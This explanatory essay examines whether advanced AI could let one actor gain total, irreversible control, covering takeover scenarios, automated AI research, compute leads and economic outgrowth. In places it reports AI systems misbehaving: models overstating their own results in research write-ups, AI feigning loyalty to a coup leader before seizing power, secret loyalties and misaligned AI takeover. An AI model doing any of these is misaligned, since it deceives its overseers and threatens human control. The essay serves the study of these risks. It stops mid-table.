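# Whether advanced AI could produce total control, and how such a transition could be predicted

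## What total control means and what it would take

Total control is power over the rest of the world, held by one person, group, state or artificial intelligence (AI) system, that nobody else can contest or reverse. No ruler or government has ever had it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the early 2000s that AI might make something like it possible, and a growing literature now covers how that could happen and whether anyone would see it coming in time to act. Much of the discussion concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A domination scenario is a course of events that ends in total control.

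Power today is very uneven, but many people and institutions hold some of it. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar points out that no country earns more than about a quarter of world income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Power is spread out partly because large projects need many workers, and workers can refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to run. An organisation that could do such work with AI systems would need to persuade far fewer people.

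The question has become more pressing because several companies now openly aim to build superintelligence and few firms control what they need to build it. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. But Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of each other in AI capabilities, which suggests that nobody had a commanding lead in mid-2026. The worry is about what would happen if somebody got one.

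### Power, superiority and permanence

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs adapt this to an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". This small change matters for AI because a company whose systems quietly shape a government's decisions then counts as having power, even if it succeeds only because nobody notices and might fail against open resistance.

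Someone can also have one kind of power without the others. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political. It gives the example of a powerful FBI official, who may struggle to become very rich or famous. Total control would therefore require superiority in all four kinds, or superiority in one so great that the others gave no protection against it.

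Bostrom calls superiority on that scale a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position strong enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction (a nuclear-armed state can devastate a rival it has no hope of governing), because the dominant party might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

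Someone who fully used such an advantage could create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

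Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that rival powers may never solve. But a bad singleton would be harder to correct than a bad state. When one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. A singleton would face none of these checks, because no society would be outside it. Still, a singleton does not have to involve total control as defined above, since the citizens of a democratic world republic could vote out the people at the top.

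Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, so stable that it persists indefinitely. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post from the founding of the research group Formation Research, puts the time scale at centuries, millennia or longer. Lock-in is broader than dictatorship, because values could lock in without any ruler to impose them. Bostrom thought a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

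### Extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs combine several of these ideas. They define extreme power concentration as a situation in which AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

An actor can begin to acquire control through better access to AI models, chips or data centres, or by building on something it already has, as when a government adds AI to its security service. A country might build up its lead over years, while a laboratory might pull ahead quickly by automating its own research. A thief or an official with emergency powers might take over systems that someone else built.

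Stead and Hobbs treat disempowerment separately because an actor with that much power would still have to use it against others. Their forms of disempowerment include coups, the slow erosion of democratic institutions, the loss of labour income, military coercion, and control over information. If people learn about the world mainly through AI systems, whoever controls those systems can influence what people believe.

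Entrenchment concerns how rulers have usually lost power. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might challenge them. Ordinary people could withhold their labour and military service. Rival countries have applied pressure, and every ruler has eventually died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these limits on power. Loyal systems could replace the ruling coalition, automation could make the population's cooperation unnecessary, a self-reinforcing lead could hold off rivals, and values built into AI systems could outlast the person who chose them. A society might also come to depend on the systems so heavily that it could not switch them off without serious harm.

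This framework sorts mechanisms but offers little evidence about how well any of them would work. It also covers somewhat more than total control, since a handful of rival rulers, each secure at home, could together disempower most of humanity while still limiting one another's power.

### Who could hold such power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize a country. A head of government already has legal authority, an army and a police force, but depends on people to carry out orders. A company's leaders may have the best AI systems but no army.

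In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) considers company leaders less likely than heads of government to gain extreme power, mainly because a company's home government can notice its growing power and is strong enough to intervene. Nonplus's two most likely routes both involve heads of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and in the other, an elected leader teams up with a leading AI company.

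A whole state or a bloc of allies could also dominate the rest of the world. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* treats this as less extreme than a coup by a small group, since power might rest with the dominant country's citizens or with its rulers. The difference could be slight for people living elsewhere, who would have no vote in either case.

Finally, the holder could be an AI system. *AI-enabled coups*, a post that accompanied Forethought's report, finds that this danger and the human one have much the same structure, in which humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. The AI does so for itself if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and for a small group if that group controls it. As events unfolded, observers might be unable to tell which was happening. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing Hadshar's article, records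 the objection that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking. Forethought describes one such case, in which a coup succeeds with the help of AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power from the coup's leader.

Humanity could lose control without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a world in which competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, step by step, until humans have lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state. It is less clear that any single agent would gain control in this scenario.

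### Two meanings of "controlled"

Engineers call an AI system controlled when it reliably does what its operator intends. In politics, control means that the people who operate the system answer to somebody else. A system under perfect control in the engineers' sense can still be used to dominate people, and it would be more useful for that than an unreliable one. Hadshar notes that fear of misalignment could make power-seekers less willing to attempt a takeover, since the AI might act against them. Solving the engineering problem would remove that deterrent.

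Forethought describes a government that hurries to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group above law and institution. A system has a secret loyalty if it has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal, the party whose instructions it is supposed to follow. In both cases, the system is working as intended from the point of view of whoever it serves.

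On this view, the difference between a good outcome and domination is whether power remains accountable. A controlled transition to advanced AI is one in which others can still check, replace or resist those who direct the systems. Elections alone would not prove that a country had managed this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a scenario without a coup in which voters who are growing rich elect whichever candidate offers the nicest material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

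Unaccountable rulers would not have to be cruel, but Hadshar does not find the hopeful case particularly compelling. She grants that a sole AI developer would feel less competitive pressure to skimp on safety, that one dominant country would remove the risk of great-power war, and that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to repress anyone. Yet even well-meaning rulers might impose their present outlook without ever questioning it, and she asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

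### The steps to total control

A domination scenario has four main steps. Someone first gains a lead, which is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. They then convert it into economic or military superiority, stop depending on people who could refuse to cooperate, and entrench themselves. Diffusion, the spread of technology from its first holder to others by trade, copying, leaks or theft, makes this harder from the start. The main reason to think a leader could advance faster than its technology spreads is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

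Every kind of holder has to complete all four steps, but which steps are difficult depends on the holder. A company has to get past its own government before it can turn its lead into military power. A head of government has to replace or win over the officials and soldiers who might disobey. A state acting as a whole can rely on its own citizens and still dominate foreigners, so its hardest task may be defeating nuclear-armed rivals. An AI system would need people to run its power stations and chip factories until machines could do that work.

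Some steps could also occur without the others. *Extreme power concentration*, from EuroSafeAI, argues that automation would shift power away from ordinary people even in a world with several leading AI powers. A ruler could use automation to become unassailable at home without having any lead over other countries. That would be a tyranny, possibly a very durable one, but rivals abroad could still contest it.

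Taking over one country is much less than taking over the world. As Hadshar observes, no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that the best strategy for a would-be world ruler might be to seize the country that leads in superhuman AI and expand from there. This would require both a successful coup and a national lead large enough to overcome everyone else. Even if a country did come to dominate the world, a few people inside it would not automatically control the world. Katja Grace (2014) made this point about the first atomic bombs in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The United States might conceivably have used the bombs to dominate the world, but any small group involved would have found it hard to do the same.

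Predicting a domination scenario depends on indicators, which are observable developments that are more likely on the way to domination than in a controlled transition. Rapid AI progress by itself is a poor indicator because it would occur in both. A government's decision to make its military AI put one person's orders above the law would be a better one.

### Three expectations about advanced AI

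*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep control of the AI that provides it. Supporters of the extinction doctrine share most of those expectations about speed and power, but predict that humans will lose control of the AI, likely resulting in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, without letting one actor prevail over the rest.

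The survey is more useful for understanding the arguments than for measuring opinion, because it collects public statements without counting how many experts hold each view. People at ControlAI and Conjecture, who call for urgent international coordination on AI, wrote the survey. Its groups also overlap, and it quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under all three headings. The replacement doctrine does not require slow progress, since the survey places some people in it who expect dramatic advances within a few years.

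Even under the dominance doctrine, a state that won the race would not necessarily come under the total control of a few people. Amadori and colleagues note that the winning state might not remain stable, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could use it against that state's government. But that problem arises only if there is a winner, and the case for expecting one rests heavily on the claim that automated AI research would turn a small lead into an insurmountable one.

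## How a short lead in AI could become a large one

AI companies improve their models partly by inventing better ways to train them. People have done most of this work so far, but if AI systems could do it, a company could use its best model to develop a successor, which would be better at developing the next one. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, which leads to more research, which leads to better models.

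The supply of research labour could grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of the work, but once its share rivals the human one, total research labour would grow at closer to the AI rate. The AI workforce is also growing faster than the supply of chips. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

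### When the loop speeds up

More labour does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. A simple model shows which effect wins.

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that a doubling of S lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times S doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Then

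growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

where k is a constant that sets the starting speed. If r is exactly 1, the power is zero and S grows by the same percentage every month. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as S rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, even though the AI researchers keep getting better.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and each doubling makes the workforce twice as productive. If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, so the second takes about four months and later ones take even less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, so the second takes a year and later ones take even longer.

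| Returns to research (r) | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | about 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely good software in under 21 months. Real software would reach limits first, so r would have to fall at some point. If r were only slightly above 1, growth would not speed up much as software improved. For the growth rate to become ten times as high, S must grow 100-fold if r is 2, but a million-fold if r is 1.2. Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, because no company has fully automated its research.

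Automation could also speed up AI progress once, without further acceleration. In that case, Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster because AI would have taken over the work.

### The same lead, a wider gap

Cotra argued in June 2026 that faster AI progress could turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. At ordinary speed, customers can use either company's models for much the same things. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-month lead equals thirty months of ordinary progress, which is the gap between the best models of June 2024 and those of December 2026.

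Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI catches up with human researchers would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. Other companies' AI might then offer no protection against it. How much the lead grows depends heavily on the size of the speed-up, and the tenfold figure is only an illustration. If progress ran two to three times faster, a three-month lead would be worth six to nine months of ordinary progress. That would be commercially valuable but probably not enough to overpower anyone.

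In all of these cases the lead stays at three months of calendar time, because a rival on the same path reaches each level, and gets its own speed-up, three months later. If the leader's progress levelled off, the rival would soon catch up. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage within a few months or lengthen the lead, perhaps by keeping its best model to itself and buying up chips the rival needed.

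### How much AI research AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt the tasks first, and METR then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

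If that trend continued, a model three months ahead of its rival could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. A model ahead by thirty months of ordinary progress could handle tasks more than 300 times as long.

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

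It is less clear how well the results carry over to ordinary work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, while OpenAI's figures implied about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since the task length METR measured in November was about the same but at the lower standard of 50% success. Companies may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, but a ratio of more than 100 is hard to explain entirely in these ways.

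AI research also requires someone to decide which ideas are worth testing, and models have done much worse at this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

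In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave well-equipped AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

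These are small samples, and Epoch AI's test involved a single technique. But the results consistently indicate that models are better at carrying out research than at directing it, which would limit the speed-up. If people spend a fifth of their research time choosing and interpreting experiments, and AI cannot help with that part, automating everything else makes research at most five times faster.

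### Whether research has already sped up

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, staffing and computing power. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

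The twofold figure is uncertain. It comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

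Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

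How much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more chips for experiments too. On that assumption, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

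METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But a company uses training compute to produce a model and research compute to test ideas, so METR and Tadepalli could both be right. Better figures on how companies divide their compute would help settle the question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures and provides a first set.

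The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding success. A loop limited to checkable problems would still improve AI, but people might continue to choose the research direction for some time.

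### How large the leads are now

As of June, the top three American companies were still within a few months of each other. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard on any task. The size of a lead therefore depends on what one measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that companies have stronger models they have not released.

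Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models.

The gap in computing capacity looks much wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These figures are for single sites, not national totals, but Horinger is among the largest AI data centres in China.

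Automating AI research could make a gap in chips matter more. Suppose a rival had 7% of the leader's compute and an equally good human research staff. By Greenblatt's formula, its software would progress about 30% as fast as the leader's. If both sides then replaced their researchers with AI running on their own chips, the rival would also have only 7% of the leader's research labour, and its software would progress only 7% as fast. China is now a few months behind with far fewer chips, and might then find it hard to stay that close.

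### Limits on compute and experiments

A lack of chips could also hold the leader back. With a fixed amount of research compute, Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and that progress ten times as fast would take about 66 times the labour. If extra labour helps this little, r has to exceed about 1.8 for the loop to accelerate, rather than 1 as in the model above.

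One reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment. The number of chips is not fixed either. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Davidson argues that the speed-up at Anthropic already rules out the most pessimistic view, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. That argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that research compute did grow faster.

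Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs, so tests on small models would not reveal them. Overall, he regards the METR findings as evidence for an accelerating loop, but says the loop might not accelerate.

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Progress therefore does not depend on ever-larger training runs, which strengthens the case for a software-driven explosion. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find better algorithms.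 Limits on compute seem more likely to keep the speed-up well below tenfold than to prevent it.

### Copying and leaks

If algorithms matter so much, rivals have a strong reason to copy them. A company can learn from published research, hire a competitor's staff, or train its own model on answers from the competitor's model. It could also steal the model itself, which is a large file of numbers. Several companies have stayed within months of each other, which suggests that good methods do not stay exclusive for long.

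A leader could make copying harder by using its best model only inside the company, so that rivals could learn only from its older models. In response to this possibility, Cotra suggests a law requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Withholding a model costs the leader revenue, and in a fast-growing AI industry it might soon be unable to afford as many chips as its competitors. But the leader could sell AI services without revealing how they work, and investors or a government might fund a few years of secrecy.

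Faster progress by the leader would also reduce the value of anything a rival copied. If the leader were progressing ten times faster than usual, a rival that took a month to start using a stolen model would have one that was out of date by what would normally be ten months of progress. But the rival would also have automated researchers, which could help it work out the rest of what it had stolen. A well-timed theft might therefore close most of the gap, if the rival had enough chips to run the model.

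Some people expect leaks to become rarer when AI replaces human researchers. Employees change jobs and talk to friends, and a few may be spies. If AI did the research, a company could share its methods with only a handful of people, and the AI workers would not leave for a competitor. This seems right for know-how, which companies already guard closely. For example, Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

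The argument is much weaker for the model itself. Someone who steals the model from an automated laboratory gets a copy of its whole research staff, which no spy could take from a human laboratory. Outsiders might also trick the AI workers into revealing secrets. Automation would probably make small leaks less common but a single theft far more damaging. It would not protect secrets during the transition, when hundreds of employees would still know how the systems worked.

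### Rivals that pool their efforts

The companies behind the leader could combine their staff and chips. Suppose three rivals, each three months behind, merge and triple their research speed. If the leader is still moving at ordinary speed, the merged company catches up in six weeks. If the leader is already moving at ten times that speed, the merged company falls behind by another seven months of ordinary progress every month, unless it automates its own research too. Pooling resources would therefore work much better before the leader speeds up.

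Merging three real companies would not triple their speed, because much of their research overlaps. They would also have to trust each other with their best ideas, and competition law might forbid the merger. A large alliance would also have more people who could leak information than the leader has, so sharing methods widely within the alliance might speed up the leader.

A government could overcome some of these obstacles by ordering companies to cooperate or by directing chips to a joint project. But it might include the leading company, and pooling would then extend the country's lead over foreign rivals. Those rivals could still try to buy access to the company's technology and catch up economically, or to sabotage its data centres.

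## How an AI lead could become economic dominance, and the British precedent

A country that led in AI might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader's economy could grow until all the others were negligible by comparison, giving it a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson calls his conclusions speculative and sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force to stop the leader.

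### Growth that widens the gap

In recent history, economies have grown exponentially, at a roughly constant percentage rate that doubles their output about every 30 years. If economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it would still be about eight times as large after a century of equal growth.

Davidson expects advanced AI to change this pattern. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, the country could build more of them, and they would produce the output to build still more. Together with faster invention, this could make the growth rate itself rise. Davidson represents the idea with a formula for hyperbolic growth:

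Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the world has two countries, with outputs of 60 and 40, that neither trade nor learn from each other. Suppose also that k is 1/1200 per year. The larger economy starts out growing at 5% a year and the smaller at 3.3%.

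| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller country reaches an output of 60 in year 10 and stays exactly ten years behind the larger one. As with a lead in AI research, the gap widens even though the delay stays the same. But this delay comes only from the difference in size, since both countries have equally good technology at any given level of output.

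The formula cannot hold up to year 20, when it gives the larger country infinite output. Shortages of energy and materials, or the time it takes to build factories, would slow growth before then. The larger country reaches an 86% share only after growing tenfold, and a 98% share only after growing a hundredfold. If both economies stopped growing at an output of 600, the larger would get there in year 18 and the smaller in year 28, after which their outputs would be equal. Whether the larger country comes to dominate therefore depends on how far accelerating growth could go. Davidson thinks it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks.

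### Trade and supply chains

Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the rest of the world formed one trading bloc without it, the US share would fall to about 3% by year 15, according to the formula with the same value of k. A country that wants to outgrow the rest of the world therefore needs more than half of world output before it stops trading with other countries.

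Davidson sees two ways that a country or bloc could come to produce more than half of world output. The United States could act together with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. By his figures they produce 50.5% of world output, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left. Alternatively, one country's early lead in AI could raise its share above half. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold over several centuries. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce just over 70% of the world total. The same rise would give China about two thirds.

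Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build replacements. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be costly. But if it cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. He thinks the leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

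His example assumes that a break in trade would hurt both sides equally. But if a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it, while the others lost only one third of theirs, the others would then have the larger combined economy. An AI leader has particular reason to worry about this because so many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Breaking off trade would be much safer after automated factories at home had replaced the main imports, but by then other countries might have automated factories too.

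### Keeping technology from spreading

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of technology to rivals. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century, partly because they could adopt technologies that already existed. Rivals could likewise copy advanced AI models, or buy the robots and chips that advanced AI produces and take them apart. Sometimes a hint is enough to help them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

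Commercial incentives also favor diffusion. AI can supply cheap expertise, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to businesses with these resources. Davidson imagines AI systems showing German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots then building more robots in Germany. If several AI companies were competing, the German firms might also keep most of the profit. The United States could therefore lead in AI while most of the new machines were elsewhere.

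A government set on outgrowing the world would have to forbid many of these sales, even though both buyer and seller would gain from them. This would make its own country poorer in the short run, and foreign AI companies might take the business. The American government tried something similar on a small scale in 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and within hours the company had disabled the models for every customer, including Americans. A lasting policy would need a way to tell foreign customers from domestic ones, and it would have to cover robots, chips and designs as well as AI models.

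Davidson doubts that the United States would make this effort against other democracies, because it would make Americans poorer and conflict with values many of them hold. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had taken power in a coup might also be willing to block trade with everyone.

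Members of a successful bloc might worry that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that the members might accept the risk, share a unifying ideology, or use AI to make promises they could not break. In a single country, the government could also stop one part of the economy from splitting off. That last reply is convincing for a country but does not help an alliance. An alliance with 50.5% of world output would need every member to trust the others not to form a smaller bloc later.

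### Space and single companies

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have an enormous economic advantage. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of that energy, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and made their own claims.

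Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. In the example with outputs of 60 and 40, the smaller country catches up once the larger one reaches the limits of its technology. But if the larger country had claimed 86% of the solar system's energy in year 18, the smaller one could master the same technology and still have far less energy to use it with. Davidson leaves open whether a country could use space to become dominant in the first place, so he considers space important mainly because it could make an existing lead permanent.

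Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's chips. It would then need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of machines and had nine months before a rival caught up, it would have to double its stock every month to exceed that figure, reaching $512 trillion.

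He expected machines to double about once a year when AI first became able to do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the company might have much better AI by the time it started building, which makes faster doubling more plausible. A company could also coordinate its trades and keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could. But its government would have strong reasons to step in, because so much industry could also produce weapons.

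Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort or whether it would succeed.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries is the closest historical precedent, because it was the first country to industrialise. Davidson's figure of an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output covers 1500 to 1900. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* put that share at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870. Eightfold is about right for the whole period, but much of the rise came before the Industrial Revolution, which began in the later eighteenth century.

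From 1700 to 1870, Britain's share of world output rose only about threefold. A threefold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the United States from 25% of world output to 50%. That is right at the threshold for outgrowing the others, while the eightfold rise would put it well above. The estimates are also rough. Broadberry notes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's figures for the years before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation".

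Britain's lead was much greater in manufacturing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages of world manufacturing output:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 32.8 |
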